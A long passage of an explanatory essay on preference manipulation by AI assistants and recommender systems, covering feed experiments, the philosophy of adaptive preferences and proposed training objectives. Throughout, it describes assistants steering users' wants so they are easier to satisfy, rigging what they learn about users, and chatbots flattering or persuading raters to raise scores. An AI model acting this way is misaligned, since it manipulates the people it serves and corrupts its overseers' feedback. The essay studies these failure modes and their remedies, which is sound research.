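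*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes another Netflix experiment. For five weeks, researchers showed each of eight groups of about a million people more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, to check their estimates of how recommendations affect viewing. To tell whether anyone had acquired a taste for unscripted shows, one would also need to know what people chose after the extra recommendations stopped.

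A lasting change in behaviour may not reflect a change in people's tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Engagement rose and stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this largely to the recommender, which had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and rearranged their feeds accordingly. Simply comparing behaviour before and after the campaign could not have distinguished this effect from a permanent change in tastes.

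### Shown in people: what they think

Opinions are closer to the θ of the models, and researchers can measure them with surveys. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks in summer 2023. X had no part in the research. Before the experiment, 1,206 of the participants were using the chronological feed, and for them the assignment could switch the algorithm on. For the other 3,759 it could switch it off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed where they were:

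| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. One of the researchers told PsyPost (2026) that such effects are small by the usual conventions, but they appeared within seven weeks, and people have used these feeds for years.

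An algorithm in use did change opinions, which supports the causal part of Russell's claim but gives weaker support to his explanation of why this happens. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media, and people used X more, possibly because the feed was more engaging rather than because their opinions had changed. Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on party allegiance or on how much people disliked the other party, so there was no sign that people became more extreme in the sense that Russell's argument needs. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure whether participants became easier to predict.

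In earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the 2020 US election did not detectably change people's political attitudes. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts did not either. These experiments measured attitudes as well as behaviour, so they count against large, quick effects on wants.

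These experiments may have missed slower or more indirect effects. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that what participants saw still depended largely on other users, whose feeds the researchers had not changed. If an algorithm shapes what everybody posts, changing a few people's feeds won't reveal it. In a more recent experiment, an outside team used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds, and this changed how those people felt about the opposing party. Because the researchers decided what to promote, the result shows that a feed can shift feelings, but not that any platform's training rewards it for doing so.

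The X experiment suggests another reason why switching an algorithm off may do nothing. The algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after going back to the chronological feed, so they didn't return to the feed they would have had without the algorithm. Their opinions may have become fixed, or the accounts may keep supplying the same arguments. If the accounts are the cause, unfollowing a few of them might undo more of the effect than turning off the algorithm.

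## Is a person worse off whose wants were made easy to satisfy?

A person whose wants were made easy to satisfy is not always worse off. But her satisfaction is poor evidence that she is no worse off, because whatever changed her wants also changed the standard she judges her life by. Philosophers disagree about whether to look instead at how the change came about, what her life is now like, what she wanted before, or whether she agreed to the change.

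Suppose a woman wants to learn the cello. Lessons are expensive and hard to arrange, so her assistant mentions them less and less and keeps suggesting jigsaw puzzles, which cost almost nothing. A year later she loves jigsaws, never thinks about the cello and says she is glad of the change. Another woman avoids olives because she expects to dislike them. Her assistant tells her that many people need a few tries and suggests having one with dinner. A month later she loves olives, and she is glad of the change too.

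Both women are now easier to please, and both endorse the change. Most people would worry about the cello and not about the olives.

### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster posed a problem for utilitarians who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. A fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If only satisfied wants count, he loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him. But he thinks them sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preferences can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls this change in wants adaptive preference formation. An assistant that scores each moment by what a person wants at that moment makes the same mistake as these utilitarians.

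Some writers have defended the fox. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster quotes, by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. Elster also quotes S.-C. Kolm, who thought the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if it did not rest on an illusion about the grapes.

Elster approves of something similar to sour grapes that he calls character planning, in which a person knows her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the two differ but finds that Elster never clearly explains how. The difference can't just be that character planning is conscious, since hardly anyone deliberately cultivates a wish for food or sleep, yet nobody considers those wishes suspect.

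Nor can the difference be that character planning follows a person's wants about what to want. Colburn takes a counterexample from Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband hates washing the dishes and wishes she did not have such disobedient feelings. If she suppressed them, she would have the wants she wants to have, but she would hardly be more her own person, because her upbringing also taught her to approve of obedience. The woman with the jigsaws is in a similar position if the same year's events led her both to take up the new hobby and to think it a good exchange.

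### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn bases his own answer on autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. An influence undermines autonomy when it is *covert*, meaning that it explains a person's preference only as long as she doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film, and the audience wants ice cream in the interval. Someone who learns of the trick may still want some, but then she either has reasons of her own for wanting it or feels a craving she would rather be rid of. In both cases, the trick alone no longer explains a sincere preference. In Colburn's view, sour grapes always work covertly and character planning never does.

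The woman with the olives passes this test because she knows who urged her to try them and why. The jigsaws are harder to judge. Suppose she finds out that her assistant dropped the cello because jigsaws are cheaper. If she had been telling herself that she was never musical, and believed it only because the lessons had stopped coming up, she was in the fox's position. But she may also love watching a picture come together, and that reason doesn't depend on secrecy. The assistant hid why she kept coming across jigsaws, but not why she likes them. So the way she lost interest in the cello can fail Colburn's test even if her new taste passes.

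Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person's preferences coherent, while sour grapes do not. As Colburn explains this view, someone with sour grapes changes her mind about one particular thing without rethinking what she values in things of that kind. For example, she might no longer want to play the cello but still long to make music. But if an AI assistant had weakened her interest in all music, her preferences would be coherent again, so more thorough steering would pass this test.

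People also care how they come to want things. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preferences about this preference-change preferences. They argue that people have good reason to prefer influences that are not manipulative, serve their interests and help them towards their own goals. The olives meet all three conditions, but the cello case fails at least the last. It fails more plainly if the assistant also made lessons slower to book, a deliberate friction that behavioural scientists call sludge. Franklin and colleagues also point to a ban in the draft EU AI Act on subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour. But the ban covers only techniques that cause physical or psychological harm, which is hard to show when the person says she is happy.

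### What she can no longer do

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can read, stay healthy and take part in public life. People who have lived with severe deprivation may learn to want little and be content with it, so a survey of their satisfaction would hide how badly off they are. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats Elster's fox as one type of adaptation, in which someone gives up a want because leaving it unfulfilled is painful. Elster's account does not cover someone who never had the chance to want the grapes, because she has no want to give up.

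By this standard the woman with the olives has gained, since she can enjoy more meals and has lost nothing. The other woman can no longer become a cellist without starting again, and she may have missed out on meeting the people she would have played with. But if the lessons would have put her in debt, the jigsaws may have left her free to do more of everything else. We can't tell from her happiness which of these is true. Someone else has to decide which things are worth being able to do, and she may reasonably resent that.

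Several philosophers think the critics of adaptive preferences go too far. For example, a violinist with arthritis who takes up choral singing and comes to love it has adapted her wants to what is available, but she is better off than if she had spent her life longing for the violin. On this view, a preference can count fully, however it began, if the person would endorse it on reflection. It is hard to say how much reflection is enough, since a quick yes is too little and nobody can compare every possible life.

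The defence works well for the violinist because nobody could give her back her hands, but the assistant could have brought up cello lessons again at any time. Even when it is wise to adapt to a limit, that does not make it acceptable to impose the limit.

A person's wants can also change through a sound process while her situation remains bad. Colburn imagines someone who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. He calls this an uncontroversial case of character planning, but allows that something may still be wrong with her situation. An assistant that openly helped a poor woman learn to like cheap food would respect her autonomy but leave her poor.

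### Which of her selves should judge?

Suppose the only evidence is how each woman rates the two possible years, by the wants she has before the change and by those she has after it. The numbers are invented, and they are the same for both women:

| | Judged by her wants before | Judged by her wants after |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaves her alone (cello, or no olives) | 60 | 30 |
| The assistant steers her (jigsaws, or olives) | 20 | 80 |

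By her wants before, the assistant should leave her alone, and by her wants after, it should steer her. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this *normatively ambiguous*. Formally, there is no policy π such that, for every θ the person could come to have,

π ∈ argmax_{π′} E_{π′}[ Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

θ stays the same throughout each sum. Each version of the person judges the whole course of events, including the parts she would live through with different wants. If one policy is best by every θ, the situation is unambiguous and an assistant can simply follow that policy.

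The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes to handle such choices by taking a weighted average over a person's past, present and future selves. If the wants before the change get weight w, steering beats leaving her alone when

20w + 80(1 − w) > 60w + 30(1 − w)

which holds when w is below 5/9. The averaging gives an answer, but whoever sets w decides the case. It also gives the same answer for the cello as for the olives unless the weights differ, and nothing in the table is a reason to make them differ.

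Derek Parfit's distinction in *Reasons and Persons* does separate them. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that a person wants something only for as long as she goes on wanting it, and others are not. The woman who avoids olives wants to avoid them only as long as she dislikes them. Her rating of 20 was a forecast of how they would taste, and the forecast was wrong. If she were asked to rate a year of eating olives and enjoying them, she would probably say about 80, and the ambiguity would disappear.

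The other woman may not want to give up music even for a hobby she would love. If so, her rating of 20 stands. But Parfit doubted that an ambition a person has lost still gives her much reason to act, even if she had wanted it fulfilled whether or not she kept caring about it. In the cello case, his doubt is a reason to favour the jigsaws, at least once she has stopped caring about music, but it doesn't justify the assistant in making her stop.

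Her wants before and after may not be the only ones that matter. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses *aspiration* for the work of coming to value something that one can't yet fully appreciate. Someone who takes up the cello to learn to hear what good players hear is aspiring. She can't say in advance what she will get out of it, so her rating of 60 is a guess, and so is the jigsaw lover's rating of 30. The cellist she might have become would have known what playing was worth to her, but the assistant kept her from becoming that cellist. The definition of normative ambiguity includes that cellist's preferences, because it covers every set of preferences the person could reach under some policy. But a developer can include only the ones someone has thought of.

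### Why the same numbers can deserve different verdicts

Carroll and colleagues give a sharper pair of examples, Bob with his conspiracy theories and Diana with her AI trainer. Both cases have the same reward numbers and the same rules for how wants change. Yet many people side with ordinary Bob, who wants to be left alone, and with energised Diana, who wants to be nudged to exercise even at times when she would be tired.

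Suppose both intuitions are right, and a system starts at random in one of the two situations. It uses a single formula to combine the reward functions into a score. Because the two situations are mathematically identical, the system will treat Bob and Diana alike and go wrong with one of them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if exactly one behaviour is correct, it may not be identifiable from the structure of the problem.

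The paper marks showing Bob the theories as undesirable but nudging Diana as hard to assess, because she may be right to want some peace. The verdict changes from wrong to doubtful when only the story changes, which is enough to show that the numbers leave something out.

Readers unknowingly fill in most of what the reward functions leave out. Conspiracy theories are usually false, so Bob's new wants rest on bad information. Exercise is good for most people, tiredness passes, and Diana has probably told herself before that she ought to get up. One objection is that the reward functions should include these facts. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the omission, but answer that nobody knows how to collect everything relevant, because present methods for learning what people want don't separate beliefs, moods and tastes. Bob and Diana could well give the same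 numbers if asked to rate their options.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, a reward function rates what the AI does but not a change from one reward function to another. They list this as a limitation, and it leaves out people's wants about what to want, which Franklin and colleagues think matter. Including these wants would help in the cello case, because the woman could say beforehand that she does not want her assistant to talk her out of the cello. It would not settle every case, and Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak wish about what to want should not automatically override a strong ordinary want.

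### Shaping people on purpose

Some of the help people value most changes what they want. A school that only gave seven-year-olds what they wanted would fail them. Aristotle thought moral education should train desire through habit, and *Constructive Alignment* traces the idea to modern democracies, which expect their institutions to develop fairness, tolerance and self-control. Public health campaigns try to make people stop wanting cigarettes, and people go to therapists to change what they want.

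Supporters of deliberate shaping can also argue that nobody's wants are a neutral starting point. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much risk they will take and how readily they obey. An assistant that refused to influence such wants would leave them as others had shaped them. Its questions would also affect what people want, since people often form their preferences while answering. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this. They note that influence may be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot, and that most systems people use will change their preferences whether or not anyone intends it.

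This is a strong case against a blanket rule that assistants must leave wants alone. It is a much weaker defense of the incentive to make people easy to satisfy, because good teachers often make their pupils harder to satisfy. A pupil who learns to love the cello wants better instruments, better concerts and more time for music. An assistant scored on satisfying her would have had little reason to teach her the cello if it could have encouraged a taste that was easier to satisfy.

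So it is useful to ask of any change whether the assistant would still have encouraged it if the new want had been harder to satisfy. A good cello teacher would have, but the assistant that picked jigsaws because they were easy to provide would not. The olives may fail this test too, if the assistant suggested them only because there was a jar in the cupboard, yet the woman would be no worse off. The question tests the assistant's reasons, and a person can benefit from something another did for poor reasons. But an assistant that selects wants by how easily it can meet them will make some people worse off, and those people will report being as satisfied as the rest.

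Consent helps distinguish the two cases, but only partly. The woman who tried olives agreed to each bite, could stop at any time and learned something from every try. The other woman could have turned down any of the jigsaws, but her assistant never asked whether she wanted to give up the cello. Asking her at the end would not make up for this, because by then she would be judging by her new wants. Asking her beforehand would also be difficult, because people don't know what it is like to love a hobby until they do.

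People can also consent to hidden influence. Colburn mentions someone who fails to change her tastes openly and asks a master of covert persuasion to change them. He counts this as character planning because she decided to use covert persuasion. A user could give an AI assistant the same permission. It would then matter a good deal whether she had asked it to make her like the cello or to make her easy to please.

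## Which changes to the objective remove the incentive, and what do they cost?

Several changes to the objective stop an assistant from gaining by changing what a person wants, but each either leaves the assistant another way to gain at her expense or rules out help she would welcome. The simplest changes fail because an assistant that judges everything by her initial preferences may hold her to them, and one that optimizes only for the next step may still steer her by accident.

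### Judging by the preferences she ends up with

People often understand an experience better afterwards, so a designer might let a person's final preferences judge everything that led up to them:

U_final = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

θ_H stands for her preferences after the last step. This objective removes the incentive to fool someone who will find out. The news site that judged each visit by the reader's preferences at the time saved its misleading headline for the last visit. A site scored by the reader's final preferences shows her honest news throughout, because a disillusioned reader would mark down every visit.

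Scoring an AI only by a person's final preferences gives no weight to what the person wanted earlier. An AI scored by Bob's preferences at the time loses 100 points by converting him to conspiracy theories and needs three steps to make up the loss. If only his final preferences count, a single conspiracy theory is worth 100 points, because by then Bob believes it, while doing nothing is worth 10. Carroll and colleagues therefore call this objective a carte blanche for influence.

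Their results for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life, are stranger. The best policy keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him. He then longs to be a poet again, so he approves of the whole course when he judges it.

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can then raise its score by persuading the rater, whether by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

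### Judging by the preferences she would have had anyway

An alternative is to weight each set of preferences by how likely she would have been to hold it if the assistant had done nothing:

U_natural = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The assistant's actions do not affect these weights, so it gains nothing by changing what she wants. Suppose it spends 5 points of effort turning the woman who wants ramen or salad into someone who nearly always wants ramen. The objective still scores it as if she wanted salad half the time, so ordering ramen every day averages 5 points, compared with 9 for asking her.

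This objective also partly removes the robot's incentive to keep the cook who had never tried onions from trying them. If she would have discovered without the robot that she likes onions, the robot has no reason to block them. But if she has time to explore only because the robot is helping her, the preferences that count are the ones she would have had without exploring, and the robot may still gain by stopping her.

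The objective also gives a bad result for Derek. Without the AI he would always stay ambitious, so the objective scores every step by his ambitious preferences, and the AI makes him a poet and keeps him one. The result is bad for the news site too. A reader who had seen only honest news would still trust the site, so each misleading headline scores 8, even though the real reader stopped trusting the site long ago and now gets 1 from a visit.

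The objective also rules out help that would improve on what she would have become alone. Without the assistant, the woman who avoids olives would have kept avoiding them. Judged by what she would have wanted then, a year with olives is worth 20 and a year without them 60, so the assistant never suggests any. A developer must also estimate what she would have wanted without the assistant. The penalty for simulated recommenders, described in the section on systems in use, did this by treating random recommendations as the absence of influence.

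### Forbidding influence

Carroll and colleagues also consider scoring each moment by the person's preferences at the time, but only allowing policies that leave the development of those preferences untouched:

maximise U_RT subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Here ξ^θ is the sequence of preferences she goes through. The constraint removes every influence incentive by definition, including the incentive to keep her preferences from changing. If the cook would have found out about onions on her own, a robot that prevents this changes the course of her preferences and violates the constraint.

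The constraint also forbids much ordinary help. In this model θ includes beliefs and moods as well as tastes, so the assistant can't tell a woman that her usual restaurant has closed, or cheer her up, unless the same change in θ would have happened anyway. It can still order a dinner she would have ordered for herself, if having someone else order it doesn't affect her. In most of the examples in Carroll and colleagues' paper, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

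### Letting one set of preferences decide

A designer who is convinced that one set of preferences, θ*, is the right one can use it to judge everything:

U_privileged = Σ_t R_{θ*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The AI leaves Bob alone if θ* is ordinary Bob's preferences, but shows him conspiracy theories forever if θ* is the conspiracy theorist's preferences. The objective is sound if θ* is chosen well, so the whole difficulty is now in choosing θ*.

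One proposal is to use the preferences a person would have if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished to be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version of this in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find such preferences. Nobody can put a person into that state to ask her, and inferring those preferences from her actual choices would require a correct model of all her biases. They cite results showing that no method can, in general, learn people's biases from their behaviour.

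Even a good θ* can lead an assistant to change the person in another direction. If ambitious Derek's preferences are the right ones, serving them means giving him a life that causes him to lose them. An assistant also has more reason to restrict someone's choices when it is serving preferences that are not hers, because what she picks will often score badly by those preferences.

### Acting only when no possible self objects

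ParetoUD, the objective that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, does not choose between a person's selves. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when θ judges every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable*, the UD of the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ she could come to have

The assistant must also choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning one for which no other passing policy is at least as good by every θ and better by at least one. Without this requirement it could always do nothing, since inaction is never worse than itself.

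ParetoUD can treat the olive and cello cases differently. Suppose the woman who avoids olives understands that she would come to enjoy them, and so rates a year of eating them at 80. Her earlier self then rates the olives above the alternative, 80 to 60, and so does her later self, 80 to 30, so the assistant may suggest them. The would-be cellist's earlier self still rates a year of jigsaws at 20 and a year with the cello at 60, so the assistant may not steer her towards jigsaws, however much she would come to love them.

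The rule often permits only inaction because any possible self can veto a policy, however much the other selves would gain. Ordinary Bob vetoes conspiracy theories because each one leaves him 110 points worse off than inaction, even though his conspiracy-theorist self would gain 200. Diana hates her trainer's nudges when she is tired, so her tired self vetoes them too.

A possible self can also veto ordinary help, even if the person never becomes that self. Suppose a woman wants pork ramen tonight, but the assistant could instead turn her into a vegetarian who is horrified at ever having eaten pork. Because that possible self would object, the assistant can't order the ramen, even if it would never do anything to make her a vegetarian. An assistant that can change people in more ways faces more of these vetoes.

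*Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule because it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, but suggest that if nothing a system could do is unambiguously good, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

ParetoUD can also approve a change that makes someone feel worse. In the dehydration example, the assistant's warnings get the man to drink two units of water a day instead of one. Every version of him prefers two units to one, so ParetoUD approves the change. But by the preferences he has at the time, his reward falls from −1 to −5 because he now worries about dehydration. ParetoUD misses this drop because each version of him applies his own level of worry to both outcomes, so the worry cancels out.

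The table shows what the best policy does under these objectives in four of the paper's examples. Where several policies tie, Carroll and colleagues list the least desirable one.

| Objective | Bob and the theories | Derek and poetry | Reader and clickbait | Diana and her trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final preferences | Shows theories | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step | Shows honest news | Nudges her |
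| Preferences without the AI | Does nothing | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait | Does nothing |
| No influence allowed | Does nothing | Does nothing | Shows honest news | Does nothing |
| ParetoUD | Does nothing | Does nothing | Shows honest news | Does nothing |

The last two objectives recommend inaction in all four examples, where inaction in the clickbait example means showing honest news. That seems right for Bob and Derek but less clearly right for Diana, who might be glad of the exercise.

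### Learning what she would have said

All these objectives assume that the AI knows the possible sets of preferences. An assistant that is still learning them may also rig what it learns, like the child who chose a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual method that prevents this in any learning process.

They explain it with an envelope. If an agent must maximise whatever reward function someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change what was written. If it must maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own reward function. If it must maximise what someone *would* have written in the next hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that about what the person would have written.

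For a general learning process ρ, the designer chooses a default policy π in advance and defines

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

Here μ is a possible environment, including how the people in it would respond, and h is a complete history of what happens. The right reward function for each environment is the R that the original process would have learned if the agent had followed the default policy, and η_π is the resulting rule. The agent's real actions can help it discover which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function is right for that environment.

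In the grid with the two parents, the default policy was to walk east to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would have said. With this goal, the agent no longer made a trip just to hear an answer it could predict, and it no longer avoided asking when both parents favoured medicine. But when the parents' answers were independent and unknown, it had to walk farther, because the father was nearer but his answer gave no information about the mother's.

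The result depends heavily on the default. If the designers had chosen a walk to the father instead, an agent that knew he would say "doctor" would have gone for the stethoscope and earned 0.9, whatever the mother thought. The method prevents the agent from influencing the answer but doesn't guarantee that the answer is good.

An assistant built this way might serve the wants that a woman would have expressed if it had never been switched on. It would gain nothing from asking her leading questions or forcing heroin on her, because neither affects what she would have said. But it would also treat her objections to its actions at most as evidence of what she would have wanted, because she would never have made them if it had been off. Armstrong and colleagues add that designers would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" exactly, which is itself a hard problem. They leave open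 whether a compromise could make an assistant almost unriggable but still easy to change while it runs.

### Ignoring reward that comes through changed wants

Farquhar and colleagues keep the ordinary reward but stop the agent from counting the part that comes through a forbidden route. They use a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. For the dinner assistant, one arrow runs from tonight's order to tonight's meal. The order and the meal also have arrows to tomorrow's tastes, since people get used to what they eat. Her enjoyment, which is the score, depends on both the meals and her tastes. The order therefore affects the score by one route through the meal alone and by others through her tastes.

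A path-specific objective cuts the arrows that run from the assistant's actions and their results into her tastes. In practice, the assistant evaluates a possible action a in these steps:

1. Choose a default action ā, such as doing nothing.
2. Predict how her tastes, Z, would develop if it took ā.
3. Calculate the reward from taking a, with her tastes developing as they would have done under ā.

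Farquhar and colleagues write the resulting objective as U_{π, Z_ā, a}, where π is the policy the agent expects to follow later. They prove that an agent trained on this objective has no instrumental control incentive over Z, because no chain of arrows now leads from its action through Z to its reward.

Suppose the assistant could spend 5 points of effort giving the woman a taste for the four cheap dishes in the cupboard. If its objective counted the new taste, it would recover the effort by the third day. Under the path-specific objective, it must evaluate the cupboard dishes as if she still wanted ramen or salad, so it would lose 5 points and gain nothing. Unlike the constraint that forbids influence, this objective allows the assistant to take useful actions that happen to change her tastes.

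The paper recommends path-specific objectives for what it calls *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Political opinions are an example, because a designer may have no right to rank them. But the method is safe only if these parts are also *stable*, meaning that accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. The method suits cases like a project that users can delete only by typing "Delete my_repo", which protects it from accidents but not from someone who wants to delete it.

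Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically when they face competing influences. The experiment on X's feed is some evidence against this. Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions within seven weeks, and nobody has shown that the company trained it to do so. Carroll and colleagues also argue that the recommender Farquhar and colleagues simulated shows how often real settings may be unstable.

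Accidental changes can also accumulate. Each calculation starts from the tastes she has now, so this month's starting point includes any taste the assistant accidentally changed last month. The objective that uses the preferences she would have had anyway avoids this, because it always starts from the tastes she had at the beginning.

Measuring an action's effect along some causal routes but not others is also hard, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't do it beyond a single step. No experiment can serve a woman ramen for a month and also observe how much she would have enjoyed it with the tastes she would have had if she had eaten none. A developer therefore needs a causal model of how tastes change, and an error in that model could leave the assistant with some reward for changing them.

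A path-specific objective removes the incentive to preserve tastes as well as the incentive to change them. A robot with this objective would not block the onions to keep the cook from learning to like them. It might still block them to get her to carry a plate now, because that incentive doesn't depend on influencing her tastes. For the same reason, an assistant that gains by removing dishes from a careless diner's menu would still have an incentive to remove them.

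### Rewarding the power to choose

Another approach is to score an assistant by how much a person can do, so that it never needs to know what she wants. Researchers measure this with *empowerment*, which they define as

C = max_{p(aⁿ | s_t)} I(aⁿ; s_{t+n} | s_t)

Here aⁿ is a person's next n actions, s_{t+n} is the state of the world n steps later, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. Empowerment is high if different choices reliably lead to different outcomes.

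If she can choose from three dishes and always gets the one she orders, her empowerment over dinner is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the assistant leaves only one dish on the menu, her empowerment falls to zero, even if that dish is her favourite. So this objective directly penalizes narrowing the menu, unlike most of the others. Keeping her away from the Ethiopian restaurant would also lower her empowerment. But the objective gives the assistant no reason to encourage a visit, because having the restaurant available adds the same amount of empowerment whether or not she ever goes.

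Her wants don't appear in the formula, because it takes the maximum over every way she could choose. An assistant that maximises C alone therefore has no reason to make her wants predictable or easy to satisfy, but doing so wouldn't lower C. If a developer combines empowerment with a score for her satisfaction, the assistant could leave every dish on the menu and still teach her to prefer the cheapest.

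Using her actual choices instead of all possible ones creates the opposite incentive. Her daily choice carries 1 bit of information if she wants ramen or salad equally often, 0.29 bits if she wants ramen 95% of the time, and 2 bits if she has the taste for four cupboard dishes. An assistant that maximised this quantity and could influence her would try to make her less predictable, whether or not she wanted more variety.

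Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming assistants. Their method, Empower, assumes that text which is easy to predict gives the programmer little influence over what comes next, so the assistant should write it for her and stop when she has a real decision to make. To find such points, the researchers take programs that people have written, cut each one off at a random place, and ask a language model how likely the continuation is. They keep the longest continuation that satisfies

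−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

and train the assistant to produce it. With η = 1, for example, the continuation must have a probability above 50%. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the first three have a joint probability of 77% and all four only 31%, so the assistant writes three and stops.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions than the baseline, but the programmers accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. In tests where a language model played the programmer, the method raised the success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained to imitate text in the ordinary way. Training the assistant did not require people to rate its answers.

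This is good evidence that an assistant can be more useful by doing less, at least in programming. It doesn't show whether such an assistant protects what people want, because the study measured which assistant participants preferred and how they used its code. The method also depends on what a language model can predict. If someone picks ramen 90% of the time and something new the rest, an assistant with a 50% threshold would fill in ramen every day. They could reject the suggestion, which is easy in a code editor, but they would have to do so every time they wanted to try something new.

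Empowerment measures how many outcomes a person can bring about, not what they are worth, so three brands of instant noodles count for as much as ramen, salad and lentil soup. An assistant that maximised a woman's empowerment would refuse to hide the games on her phone while she finished a report, even if she asked, unless hiding them opened up more options later than it closed off now. The measure also doesn't protect other people. Reserving the whole kitchen for her would increase her empowerment but leave her flatmate unable to cook. Empowerment is also hard to calculate over long periods or in complicated settings, and according to Ellis and colleagues, earlier work on empowering people mostly used simple grids and video games.

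### Setting several limits at once

*Constructive Alignment* combines some of these ideas. It proposes that an assistant should maximise its estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that satisfy five limits on how it affects her:

- *Inner coherence* limits the conflict between her momentary wants, her goals, her longer commitments and her values.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how much she would reject the whole course of events by her final preferences.
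- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast her preferences move away from a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not grow, on average.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* asks the assistant to keep more options open for her when it is less sure what she wants.

Epistemic integrity would help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which are identical in Carroll and colleagues' numbers. Conspiracy theories would usually add to Bob's factual errors, while a nudge to exercise wouldn't necessarily add to Diana's. Reflective endorsement wouldn't help Bob, because he would endorse the change once he became a conspiracy theorist. Judging by final preferences has the same weakness, so the other limits have to cover the cases that reflective endorsement misses.

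Bounded influence is a looser form of the constraint that forbids influence. At each step it measures

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_{π₀}[θ_t])

where π₀ is the baseline policy and d is a measure of distance. Neither Δ(t) nor its total over time may exceed a set limit. The baseline doesn't have to be inaction. For an educational assistant it could be a human tutor, which would allow the assistant to teach someone to love the cello.

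However, the formula compares only average preferences, so it can miss changes that make a person easier to predict. For example, if a woman wants ramen on half of all days, the assistant could turn her into someone who wants it either every day or never, with equal probability. On average she would still want ramen half the time, so Δ(t) would be zero and the policy would pass. But once the assistant learned which preference she had, it could predict her perfectly. Comparing the whole distribution of preferences, as Carroll and colleagues' constraint does, would detect this change.

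Empowerment under uncertainty is the limit most relevant to exploration and menus, and the paper describes it only in words. It would have stopped the assistant that narrowed a menu when it was 60% sure of someone's favourite dish. But an assistant that treats choices from a narrowed menu as free choices can become 99.6% sure without learning anything, and the limit would then no longer stop it.

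The paper contains no experiments and leaves the distances, thresholds and baseline for others to choose. It also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's preferences are already becoming harmful, as with addiction. An assistant may then have to change that person's preferences to preserve their ability to choose.

### The remedies compared

Most of these remedies were designed for assistants that gain by changing preferences. Narrowing a person's options can benefit the assistant even if her preferences never change, because it prevents mistakes she would make when choosing. Changing which preferences are used to evaluate the outcome doesn't remove that benefit. ParetoUD removes it if the assistant treats each taste she might already have as a possible self. In the menu example, removing two of the three dishes would leave the selves who preferred them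 with 1 instead of 1.576, so the assistant could not do it, however sure it was of her favourite.

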